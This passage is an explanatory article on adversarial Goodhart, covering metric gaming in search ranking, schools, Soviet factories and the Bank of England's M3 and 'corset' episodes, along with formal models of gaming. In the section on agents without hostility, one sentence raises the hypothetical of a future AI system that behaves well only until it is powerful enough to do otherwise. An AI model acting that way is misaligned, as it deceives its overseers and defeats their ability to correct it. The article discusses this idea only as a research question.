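# Adversarial Goodhart in search ranking, exam coaching and audited accounts

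## What is adversarial Goodhart?

Adversarial Goodhart is the failure of a metric because someone who knows it is in use, and wants something other than what it is meant to measure, produces results that score high but are worth little. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority relies on them for control. The failure can happen wherever one party scores another, and some of the clearest cases are in search engines, schools and company accounts.

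A search engine counts the links that point to a page, because people mostly link to pages they find useful. A shop that buys a few thousand links rises in the results without its page becoming any more useful.

A school authority judges schools by their pupils' scores on a standard test. Teachers respond by drilling pupils on the kinds of questions the test usually contains, and the pupils' scores rise more than their knowledge of the subject does.

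Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, paid its executives bonuses for reporting higher earnings. The bonuses encouraged them to inflate the earnings statements and to chase short-term gains at the cost of later profit, according to a Wikipedia passage in the forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*.

Each case has the same parts. The *goal* is what somebody wants but cannot observe directly, such as useful pages, learning or a sound company. The *metric* is the observable number used in its place. The *decision-maker* is whoever acts on the metric, here the search engine, the school authority and the company that pays the bonus. The *agent* is the person or firm that is scored and can change its behaviour in response. *Gaming* means raising the metric without advancing the goal, and *improvement* means raising the metric by advancing the goal.

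*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) explains why decision-makers can rarely reward the goal itself: they cannot see most goals directly, they cannot foresee every circumstance in which a metric will be used, and they have to rank options, which pushes them towards a single number. Using a metric causes trouble only when the agent gains or loses by it and can change it without advancing the goal. For example, a shop can buy links, a teacher can drill question types, and an accountant can book a sale early.

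### Gaming and improvement

Wanting a higher score is not a sign of gaming. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies to get a better test result and really does learn more. Gaming and real improvement differ in their effect on the goal, which can be hard to see from outside.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the difference by cause and effect. Its example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and amend). Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, the extra contributions raise their scores but not their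 skill. The company's old records may look the same in either case, since skilled applicants have more contributions in both.

Their formal measure compares the average quality Y of the population after everyone has responded to a decision rule f with the average quality before:

I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y]

A rule with a positive I(f) rewards improvement, and any other rule rewards gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as rewarding improvement even if some individuals game it, so the paper also gives a version for individuals. Its main theorem shows that finding a rule that rewards improvement is in general as hard as working out which features cause the quality and which are only correlated with it.

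Miller and colleagues show by example that a metric can lead agents to improve quality even if it is only a symptom of quality. Suppose a feature X causes quality, quality causes a symptom Z, and the rule uses only Z. If raising X and Z together is easier for the agent than raising Z alone, the agent will raise both, and quality will go up even though the rule doesn't use X. So whether agents game a metric depends partly on how hard each way of raising it is.

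Most of the early formal work treated every response as cosmetic. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) allows for both cosmetic and real change. In its model, an applicant who acquires new features also acquires the success rate that people with those features had before. In the one-dimensional case, the best pass mark is at least as high as the best mark for applicants who never respond, and no higher than the best mark for applicants whose responses are all cosmetic. A decision-maker who treats all preparation as cheating may therefore set the pass mark too high. The result assumes that features keep their old meaning once people start to pursue them. This assumption is reasonable for coursework but unreasonable for bought links, and it is close to the regularity that Goodhart expected to collapse.

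### The four variants

Gaming is one way a metric can fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which the statistical relationship between goal and metric collapses under optimisation. In their model, a decision-maker selects, from many possible states of the world, those whose metric reaches some threshold. Their classification builds on Scott Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each variant with height and basketball.

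In regressional Goodhart, the metric measures the goal imperfectly, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. A random seven-footer will probably play basketball worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches. In extremal Goodhart, the metric reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on a metric that does not cause the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, using the metric gives other people a reason to tie their own aims to it, as when aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height.

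The first three of these involve no opponent. The measuring error in a list of heights does not change when a scout decides to recruit from it. In the adversarial variant, someone who knows or guesses the rule chooses the error that benefits them. This undermines the usual way of checking a metric, which is to see how well it has tracked the goal in the past, because records from before the rule contain little gaming. Mateusz argues in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that a policy which minimises losses from random noise will probably fail when an opponent selects the noise.

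The adversary can also use the other variants. Garrabrant points out that extreme scores are rare, and that manipulating a few extreme cases is easier than manipulating the whole population. Garrabrant also considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

### Misalignment and a worked selection

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the decision-maker has given the agent a reason to care about the metric. They call the case without such an incentive *adversarial misalignment*. In this case, the agent has its own goals, knows that the decision-maker will later use a metric to select, and makes its own selection first.

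*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives an example from electricity markets. Some power grids set output and prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. A power station's owner can plan maintenance around the program to shift prices in its own favour, as the American energy company Enron did legally. Enron needed only to be able to predict how the program would respond to changed inputs, without anyone offering it a reward for changing them.

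The simplest model of misalignment in the 2018 paper bears the name "Campbell's law", after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned in 1979 that indicators used for social decisions attract corruption. It has two lines:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A·X

G_R and M_R are the goal and metric of the decision-maker (called the "regulator" in the paper, hence the R). G_A and M_A are the agent's goal and metric. X is the error in the decision-maker's metric, the part of the score unrelated to the goal. The agent chooses M_A after seeing M_R. Because M_A is the product of G_A and X, it is high when both are high and also when both are low.

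For example, suppose G_R and G_A can each be +1 or −1, and X can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. If the three variables are independent and each variable's values are equally likely, there are 16 equally likely states. Each state could represent a web page, where G_R is whether the page is useful, G_A is whether it sells the agent's product, and X is its number of links compared with the average.

The decision-maker keeps every state in which M_R is at least 2. A state with G_R = +1 passes if X is 1 or 3, and a state with G_R = −1 passes only if X is 3. Each of these three combinations occurs with both values of G_A, so six states remain. Four of them have G_R = +1, so the metric, though crude, has raised the share of good states from 1/2 to 2/3. Three of the six have G_A = +1, the same share as in the whole population, because the rule is unrelated to the agent's goal.

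If the agent goes first and keeps only the states with M_A = 3, four remain, two with G_A = +1 and X = 3, and two with G_A = −1 and X = −3. The agent has gained nothing so far, since its goal is met in half of them, as before. The decision-maker then applies the same threshold. Whatever their G_R, the states with X = 3 pass and those with X = −3 fail. Both surviving states have G_A = +1, and one of them has G_R = +1.

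| What the agent keeps first | States that then pass | Share with G_R = +1 | Share with G_A = +1 | Average M_R of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no agent) | 6 of 16 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2.67 |
| M_A of at least 1 | 3 of 8 | 2/3 | 1 | 2.67 |
| M_A = 3 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |

The selection now serves the agent perfectly but is no better for the decision-maker than drawing states at random. The decision-maker would not learn this from the metric, because a larger fraction of candidates passes than before and their average score has risen from 2.67 to 3.

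In the middle row, an agent that merely keeps states with M_A of at least 1 already gets everything it wants, and the decision-maker loses nothing, so an agent can capture a metric without ruining it. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that even weak selection by the agent is enough to hijack the decision-maker's choice, and the arithmetic supports this. The decision-maker starts to lose only when the agent selects so hard that the error decides every case and G_R no longer affects who passes.

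The agent's metric would be useless to it on its own. Because X averages zero here, M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over the full set of states and become correlated only among the states the decision-maker keeps. Manheim calls M_A "a purely parasitic choice" for this reason. The agent arranges the candidates so that the decision-maker's final sorting serves the agent's goal.

### Cobra effects

Unlike Enron, teachers and executives are usually given a reward tied to the number. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures *cobra effects*. The decision-maker adds the metric, M_R, to the agent's existing goal, hoping that the agent will pursue the decision-maker's goal in order to raise M_R.

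In the *normal cobra effect*, the agent looks for another cause of the metric, one that the decision-maker had not noticed or that had never varied before, and uses it to raise the metric. This cause was not affecting the metric when the decision-maker judged it a good measure. Examples include links for sale and an accounting choice that no manager had any reason to make until a bonus depended on it.

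In the *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent has the same new incentive but selects among cases without changing the causes that produce the metric. An example would be a school that is judged on its average score and persuades its weakest pupils to stay at home on the day of the test. The average goes up, although no pupil's score changes. This kind of selection worsens the regressional or extremal error already in the metric.

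The term "cobra effect", coined by the German economist Horst Siebert in 2001, refers to a story about British India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant rightly call it a "supposed situation". Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story to a London newspaper of September 1873, which reported that "it was alleged" that people bred cobras for the reward, but added that there seemed no limit to the number of wild snakes available. In 1877 the government of Bombay refused to raise its rewards, arguing that this would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary replied that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable" and that, to the best of his knowledge,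 cobras had never bred in confinement.

The Society campaigns for snakes and is not neutral, but it quotes dated documents and found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The events in the story probably never happened.

A rat bounty in Hanoi is better supported. John and colleagues, following a 2003 account by Vann, report that French officials began paying for dead rats in 1902 and switched to paying for tails when the corpses became a nuisance. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats.

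### Is it a single category?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises two objections to the adversarial variant. One is that it is too broad. A lie about height, a bought link and an inflated profit have little in common except that somebody benefits, so the post suggests finer divisions. In one, the reward has its maximum in the wrong place. In another, the maximum is right but the local incentives are bad, as when a tax rate jumps at a certain income and people near that income have reason to stay below it. In a third, the agent controls the reports that the decision-maker relies on.

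The other objection is that adversarial Goodhart is defined by who is involved, while regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal Goodhart, are defined by how variables relate. Categories defined in such different terms can overlap, and it is hard to show that together they cover every case. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, a teacher who alters grades commits a causal error if the teacher is the decision-maker and an adversarial one if the teacher is the agent, even though the act and its effect on the numbers are identical.

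The critic later softened on both points, accepting that Goodhart effects may not fit any single formalism and coming to think that "adversarial" is a good category that needs subdividing. The critic would rather drop the regressional variant, because ordinary measurement error does not make a metric worse than it already was. Replying under the post, Manheim conceded that the adversarial case was the least clear of the four and offered a partial reduction, in which every failure among several agents is a single-agent failure caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. Mateusz goes further and treats adversarial Goodhart as a special case of the world changing between when a decision-maker learns a relationship and when they act on it.

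These reductions look statistically correct. An unlucky sample could have produced the same numbers as the worked example. The practical argument for a separate category is that the remedies differ, and Garrabrant's post lists them for each variant. For regressional error, the best choice is still the option with the highest score, and it helps to use a metric that tracks the goal more closely. For extremal error, one picks an option whose score is high but not too high. For causal error, one checks that the metric causes the goal before trying to raise it. For an adversary, the first suggestion is to keep the metric secret, which would not help against noise.

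Manheim notes that settling for a good-enough score can prevent accidental over-optimisation but does not protect against agents who exploit the rule. In the example above, when the agent keeps only states with M_A = 3, lowering the decision-maker's threshold from 2 to 0 lets through the same two states. Raising it to 4 would restore the selection, because only a state with both X = 3 and G_R = +1 scores that high, but this works only as long as the agent cannot push X past 3. Garrabrant mentions, but does not recommend, the related tactic of pursuing a very simple metric so hard that adversaries have no room to interfere.

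### Agents without hostility

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that responds to the rule and has different aims from the decision-maker's. The agent need not be malicious, despite the word "adversarial". Manheim's definition of failures among several agents allows for malicious behaviour but does not require it. John and colleagues put "gamed" in quotation marks because the people concerned may simply be responding rationally to their incentives. A teacher who drills question types may reasonably believe that the authority asked for this.

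Conscious intent may also be unnecessary. John and colleagues argue that a metric can drift from its goal through selection alone, if whatever scores well survives and spreads. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which still uses the four variants, likewise treats the gap between metric and goal as a property of the metric rather than of anyone's intent, and adds that the gap widens as pressure on the metric increases. This view is compatible with a separate adversarial category, because the gap may lie in the metric from the start while how quickly and thoroughly it is exploited depends on the agent. Garrabrant applies the adversarial variant to a future AI system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, but experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems are agents of this sort.

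The word "gaming" also implies a judgement. Miller and colleagues define it from the decision-maker's point of view, and acknowledge that "good" and "bad" usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether or not their actions count as improvement.

The snake bounties contain a small example of this. The Bombay naturalists thought the breeding rumour had started because people who found snakes' eggs in the forest kept them until they hatched, then claimed the reward if the young were venomous. The society's secretary told the government that this practice deserved encouragement, though an official who had heard the rumour might have called it fraud.

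## What did Goodhart and Campbell observe?

Goodhart and Campbell both wrote about governments that had come to depend on a number. In the early 1970s Goodhart advised the Bank of England, whose money supply figures no longer matched the predictions from its own research. Campbell, an American social psychologist, wanted to know how a government could find out whether its social programmes worked.

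### The merry-go-round

In the late 1960s the British authorities restrained credit by setting ceilings on bank lending. The large high-street banks, known as the London clearing banks, also ran a cartel that fixed the interest they paid on deposits and charged on loans. In May 1971 the Bank of England published a plan called Competition and Credit Control, and that September the ceilings and the cartel ended. The authorities now intended to influence credit through interest rates and by buying and selling government debt.

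They wanted to control inflation, and their main metric was M3, or "broad money", which consisted of the notes and coin held by the public plus the deposits of UK residents at UK banks. Economists, including Goodhart, had found fairly stable relationships between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates in data from the 1950s and 1960s.

The relationship failed for M3 within two years of the reform. M3 grew by 28% during 1973 and bank lending to the private sector by 33%, according to the Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, quotes an official analysis from October 1973. Over the previous half-year, M3 had risen by £3,700 million, an annual rate of almost 30% and £1,000 million more than officials had forecast. Most of the error came from bank lending, which they had underestimated by £890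 million.

Goodhart traces the failure to the gap between the rate banks charged on loans and the rate they paid on deposits. Under the cartel this gap had never changed, so researchers could not have detected its effect in the old data. Once the banks were free to compete for market share, they bid up deposit rates and kept lending rates low.

Most large companies had both money on deposit and some unused overdraft, so they could pay a bill from either. Running down the deposit was cheaper when the overdraft rate was well above the deposit rate. But when the two rates were close, a company lost little by borrowing and leaving its deposit alone, which raised both bank lending and M3.

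At times in 1972 and 1973 the gap became negative. Suppose a company can draw on its overdraft at 11% while another bank pays 12% on large deposits. If the company borrows £1 million and deposits it at the other bank, it earns £10,000 a year. Bank lending and M3 each rise by £1 million, although nobody has spent anything. Bankers called this the "merry-go-round" or "round-tripping".

The Bank's main tool for restraining credit made things worse. It could call for "special deposits", which obliged each bank to place a percentage of its funds with the Bank of England. The calls rose from 1% in December 1972 to 5% a year later, and the Bank expected banks that were short of funds to lend less. Instead they bid harder for deposits, which raised deposit rates further relative to lending rates. They also bought Treasury bills, which counted towards a reserve that every bank had to hold, and this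 lowered the yield on the bills. The Bank at that time set its own lending rate by a formula based on that yield, and overdraft rates followed the Bank's rate. A call for special deposits therefore tended to raise the rates companies earned on deposits while easing the upward pressure on the rates they paid on overdrafts.

It is less clear how much of the growth in M3 was artificial. The October 1973 analysis attributed perhaps a third of the forecasting error, or about £300 million, to merry-go-round operations in July and August, and concluded that underlying credit had also grown much faster than expected. Goodhart still thinks that much of the increase meant little for the real economy, but this view depends on how many companies merely left their deposits alone, which nobody could count. He also accepts that monetary policy encouraged an unsustainable boom. Inflation later peaked at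 over 25%, and economists still disagree about how much of it to blame on money and how much on oil prices and wage indexation.

In February 1971 Goodhart advised colleagues at the Bank to pay more attention to M1, a narrower measure consisting mainly of cash and current accounts, because the reform would make M3 misleading. Goodhart also wanted to keep the power to cap deposit rates in case competition became excessive. The paper that went to the Treasury toned down the first suggestion and left out the second. It argued that ceilings had had no detectable effect on M3 when they were imposed, so lifting them should have none either. Goodhart maintains that everything in the paper was accurate on its own terms. However, the evidence came from years when the cartel was in place, and the cartel was about to end too.

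### The corset

By November 1973 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates. The Bank of England asked Goodhart for a method, and within days he had compared four. He preferred a penalty on growth in banks' interest-bearing deposits. The Bank announced it on 17 December as the supplementary special deposits scheme, and a colleague named it the "corset" because it would hide the flab underneath.

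The scheme allowed each bank's interest-bearing deposits to grow at a set rate, at first 8% over six months. A bank that exceeded the limit had to deposit part of the excess with the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. The share was 5% for the first slice of excess growth, 25% for the next and 50% for anything beyond that.

A simple formula gives the effect on a bank's costs. If a bank pays interest at rate r on a new deposit and has to lodge a fraction d of it, it can lend only the remaining 1 − d, so each pound it lends costs

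r / (1 − d)

If a bank pays 12% on deposits, funding a new loan costs about 12.6% in the lowest band, 16% in the middle band and 24% in the top band. A bank in the lowest band could easily absorb the penalty, but one in the top band would lose money on almost any extra loan unless it charged a much higher interest rate.

Banks could avoid the penalty by lending in ways that the scheme did not count. The most important method was to guarantee a customer's bill, a written promise by a company to pay a fixed sum on a given date. An investor who might otherwise have held a deposit at the bank bought the bill instead. The customer got the money, and the investor held something about as safe and as easy to sell as a bank's certificate of deposit. Because the bank had only given a guarantee, neither a loan nor a deposit appeared on its balance sheet, and the transaction counted towards neither M3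 nor the total that the corset penalised.

The Bank of England's review gives the value of these bills held outside the banks, which people in the markets called the "bill leak", for each of the three periods when the corset applied.

| Corset in force | Bill leak at or before the start | Bill leak at its peak or at the end |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million |
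| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million | nearly £2,700 million |

Once the scheme ended, the leak fell back below £500 million.

Banks found other ways round the corset. Discount houses, which were specialist dealers in short-term bills, were exempt from the scheme. Banks could subtract certain loans to these houses, which could then use the money to buy bills from the banks. Small banks were also exempt, and they grew unusually fast during the third period. Some banks may have persuaded customers to borrow elsewhere for the one day a month when the count was made.

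Banks also built up interest-bearing deposits when they expected the corset to return, because a higher starting level meant a higher limit. Between July 1977 and June 1978, when no corset was in force, these deposits grew by 21% while sterling M3 grew by 14%. The authorities responded by backdating the next starting level to the six months ending in April 1978.

In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which left British companies free to deposit and borrow sterling abroad, where the corset did not apply. The Bank asked British banks not to use this route but had no means of stopping foreign ones. It ended the scheme in June 1980, and the deposits it had penalised rose by about 14% in the first month afterwards. Officials couldn't tell how much of this was old business coming back and how much was new.

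The Bank concluded that the corset had largely stopped round-tripping and contained the growth of large deposits, and in all three periods the rates on such deposits fell relative to lending rates. Its effect on credit as a whole is much harder to judge, because the authorities announced it each time alongside other measures. The bill leak did not deceive everyone, since analysts estimated its size from published figures and quoted an "adjusted" M3 that included it. The Bank considered bringing the bills into the scheme but thought this would only drive business into forms that were harder to measure.

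### Were the banks and companies adversaries?

The merry-go-round is a poor example of adversarial Goodhart. The companies responded to a difference between two interest rates. None of them gained from a higher M3, and they would have made the same trades if nobody had measured it. Garrabrant traces Goodhart's remark mainly to adversaries, but the events of 1972 and 1973 that did much to prompt it look more like a relationship that failed because the rules of banking had changed. The nearest thing to an adversary was a bank that defeated the purpose of a call for special deposits by bidding for funds to meet it, but even that bank was trying to keep its customers rather than raise M3.

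The corset fits the definition well. The banks knew the rule and the penalty, wanted to keep lending, and moved business outside what the metric covered. Because a low score was a good one, they gamed the metric by keeping it down without restraining credit.

The authorities were victims, but they also seem to have gamed the figures themselves. In his paper of November 1973, Goodhart described the purpose of the new control as "presentational", apparently "to reduce the observed rate of growth of the monetary aggregates" without necessarily affecting the real economy. He called it a "cosmetic job" and a "new gimmick" whose novelty might distract people from what it did. He has since said that he wrote the paper in a deeply cynical spirit and is still proud of it. If we treat the investors and politicians who judged the government by its money figures as the decision-makers, then the government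 was itself an agent improving its score.

Goodhart describes a general problem with targets in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). Authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by those they regulate.

### Goodhart's remark

Goodhart stated the law in July 1975 at a conference in Sydney organised by the Reserve Bank of Australia. The first corset had ended only a few months earlier, so most of the evidence on the corset came later. In the conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), Goodhart called Britain's experience since 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy" and wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

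The encyclopedia entry describes Goodhart's remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Goodhart writes that by 1975 several countries had chosen a money measure to guide policy, usually the one that had best tracked incomes, and that many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. Some breakdown was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen.

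British experience fits this pattern, since M3, the official index, departed from its predicted path while M1, which the Bank had passed over, stayed close to its own for several years. But the banking reform could also explain the difference. M3 included the interest-bearing deposits that banks had just become free to compete for, whereas M1 was mostly money that paid no interest, so M3 might well have departed from its path after the reform even if the Bank had used M1 as its guide. Britain also had no published target for M3 until 1976, a year after the conference.

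Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes a more careful version from Goodhart. He said that past relationships depended on the policy in force at the time, so if the policy changed there would be "no guarantee of their exact continuation". This describes the events of 1971 to 1973 better than the famous line does, since it allows for a policy change to break a relationship even when nobody is using it for control.

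### Campbell's cases

Campbell (1976) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, written for the new profession of programme evaluation, which uses statistics and experiments to judge whether public programmes work. Near the end, Campbell warned about the profession's own tools in two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". Campbell described the evidence for these laws as serious but mostly anecdotal.

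Campbell's example of vote counts and census figures in Chicago comes closest to a controlled comparison. Elaborate safeguards protected the vote counts, while the census had few, and these were easy to evade. Yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long determined who got jobs, money and power. Politicians had made so little use of the census that for decades they had neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each one. One city proves little, but the comparison is stronger than it looks because people distrusted the vote counts despite their better protection.

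Police departments provided an example of both laws. Some authorities judged them by their "clearance rate", the share of reported crimes that they solved. Campbell relied on Jerome Skolnick's 1966 research. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime, and this was hard to check because there was no other record. They could also bargain with a burglar they had caught, who would get a lighter sentence for confessing to more past burglaries, which improved the department's figures. Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. This made the clearance rate wrong, and it also meant that the courts were giving lighter sentences to people who had, or claimed to have, a longer criminal record.

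In Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that test. Most people thought this scandalous, but the contractors had pointed out a real weakness in the contract, which treated the metric as the goal. Campbell thought that test scores could be a good guide to what pupils had learned under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value once teaching was aimed at raising them. Later researchers have measured how far scores can rise without matching gains in learning.

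Campbell also repeated rumours of subtler methods, such as giving the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Another was to admit only the pupils who had scored lowest. Some of them would have had a bad day and would tend to score higher next time without any teaching. This is close to the non-causal cobra effect described earlier.

The Soviet examples came from studies published in the 1950s. Planners had several reasonable ways to summarise a factory's output, but each distorted production when it became the official goal. A nail factory made its largest nails when judged by total weight and its smallest when judged by the number of items. A factory judged by the value of its output kept making a single product to avoid losing time changing its tools. It may be too harsh to call this cheating, since the managers did what they were rewarded for,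 but the country ended up with too many of some goods and too few of others.

Campbell's last case was the "body count" in Vietnam. Early estimates of enemy dead had been absurdly high, so the American military began counting only bodies left on the battlefield, which was meant to be more cautious and easier to verify. Commanders then used the count to rate individual units, and having bodies to count became a goal. In a war against guerrillas who could be of either sex and almost any age, soldiers could easily count dead civilians as enemy. Campbell blamed this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre at My Lai, but he cited no evidence, and this is the weakest step in his argument. The case still illustrates that rewarding a number can be dangerous even when the number is hard to invent, because people may set out to produce what it counts.

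### Campbell's remedies

Campbell expected the problem to grow as governments evaluated more programmes with numbers. He suggested studying how people had discovered corruption in the past and building similar safeguards into new systems. In Texarkana the outside evaluator had exposed the contractors, and in a similar scheme in Seattle the teachers' union had kept watch. Campbell also wanted researchers to study indicators that seemed hard to corrupt, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The index is the better model because it already influenced policy, whereas by Campbell's account the census had stayed uncorrupted partly because politicians ignored it.

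Another suggestion was to use several imperfect indicators together, though Campbell noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted in 1956 that this would help. Elsewhere in the paper, he advised evaluators to collect the opinions of staff, clients and neighbours, and to distrust a statistical result that contradicted those opinions until they understood why.

The most radical proposal was to evaluate policies and refuse to evaluate people. Campbell thought this morally right, but he admitted that he also had the less noble motive of protecting studies from administrators and clients, who can sabotage a study and will try to if their careers depend on it. Removing the reward addresses the cause of gaming more directly than any audit, but it is little use to an authority that has to decide which school to close or which contractor to pay. Campbell offered these remedies as proposals, and a later section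 covers the evidence on how well such measures work.

### Who was first?

Campbell's paper containing the two laws dates from December 1976, but people usually cite an article from 1979, which makes Campbell's law look later than Goodhart's. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. The talk is recorded in a note in the 1976 paper, but it is unclear from the note whether that version already included the laws. Campbell cited work from 1971 for the underlying comparison between indicators and votes.

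A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia lists *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first paper to mention Goodhart's law. The conference volumes came out in 1976.

Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has priority over Goodhart, because versions of the idea go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell "arguably" came first. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim drops the "arguably" and treats the two discoveries as independent. Campbell has the better case for having published the idea first, but neither he nor Goodhart was the first to notice the problem. Campbell's own examples draw on Ridgway's 1956 essay and on books about Soviet industry from 1954 and 1957.

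The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appeared in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. She was restating a point from Keith Hoskin, who had extended Goodhart's law from monetary policy to accountability in general a year earlier. Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also a stronger claim. Goodhart said that a regularity will "tend to" collapse under pressure, whereas Strathern's sentence has no such qualification and applies to any measure.

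### What the two laws claim

Goodhart's law is about prediction. It does not specify why a relationship such as the one between M3 and incomes fails, and it can hold even if nobody is dishonest. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique, that economists cannot use relationships estimated under one policy to predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Steele considers Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two, because Lucas thought economists could still make useful forecasts if their models included how rational people would respond.

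Campbell's laws are about corruption, and he adds that rewarding a number can damage the activity it measures. When M3 became misleading, the Bank lost a guide to policy, but the merry-go-round did little harm beyond taking some of the banks' profits. When a police department trades lighter sentences for confessions, the justice system gets worse even if nobody uses the clearance rate again. Campbell's account is therefore closer to adversarial Goodhart, because almost all his cases involve someone who knows what the number is for and gains by changing it.

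Campbell also claimed that corruption should increase with an indicator's use. Neither law gives a rate, so a decision-maker cannot use either to predict how much gaming will follow from doubling a bonus or publishing a formula. The corset provides a rough test of Campbell's claim. In the first two periods few banks paid penalties, and the bill leak grew by £150 million and then £110 million. In the third, demand for credit pushed many banks up against their limits, and the leak grew by about £2,500 million. The third period was also the longest, and the Bank of England points out that alternative markets take time to develop, so these figures cannot separate the effect of stronger pressure from that of more practice.

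## When does gaming a metric pay, and what does it destroy?

Since Goodhart and Campbell wrote, economists and computer scientists have built models of how much gaming a given reward will produce. These models assume that manipulation takes resources, and that an agent keeps manipulating as long as the reward for the next unit of score is worth more than the resources needed to gain it.

### The price of a higher score

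Imagine a shop whose page would attract x links if nobody counted them. A search engine does count them, and sends the shop extra customers worth β for each link. The shop can also buy m links. The first few are cheap, but each further link costs more than the last because willing sellers run out, and the total bill is c·m²/2. The number c is the shop's gaming cost. The shop's profit from links is

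β(x + m) − c·m²/2

The next link costs about c·m, so the shop keeps buying until c·m equals β. It therefore buys

m = β/c

If each link brings in £2 and c is £0.10, the shop buys 20 links, which cost £20 and bring in £40. With this cost function, an agent always spends half of what gaming brings in.

The natural number of links, x, does not appear in the answer, so the shop buys the same number of links whether its page is useful or useless. Buying some links is also profitable however small the reward is, because the first link costs almost nothing. This changes if there is a fixed cost, such as a £30 consultant's fee that the shop has to pay before it can buy any links. A gain of £20 would then not be worth having. If each link were worth £4 to the shop, it would buy 40 links and clear £80 before the fee, so it would hire the consultant. A decision-maker who raises the stakes gradually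 may therefore see no gaming for a long time and then a lot of it.

Suppose every shop has the same c. Each one adds 20 links, so the order of the results stays the same, and the search engine can subtract 20 from every count. No shop gains anything, but any shop that stopped would fall 20 links behind the others. The loss is the £20 that each shop spends.

### Unequal costs

Gaming destroys information when some agents find it easier than others. To see how much, let quality vary across shops with a variance of 1, and suppose that x would measure it perfectly if nobody gamed. Suppose also that gaming costs have nothing to do with quality. Each shop's score is then x + β/c, and the variance of the scores is 1 + β²·Var(1/c). The second term is noise from gaming. The squared correlation between metric and quality, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality, is

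1 / (1 + β²·Var(1/c))

For example, suppose half the shops have c = 1 and the other half cannot game. Then 1/c is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its variance is 1/4. The last column of the table assumes that quality is normally distributed.

| Reward β | Added by each shop that games | Noise variance | Squared correlation with quality | Chance that a random gaming shop outranks a random honest one |
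|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 76% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 99.8% |

Halving every shop's cost has the same effect as doubling the reward. Manipulation doubles and the noise variance quadruples. At β = 1, the squared correlation therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the search engine has changed nothing.

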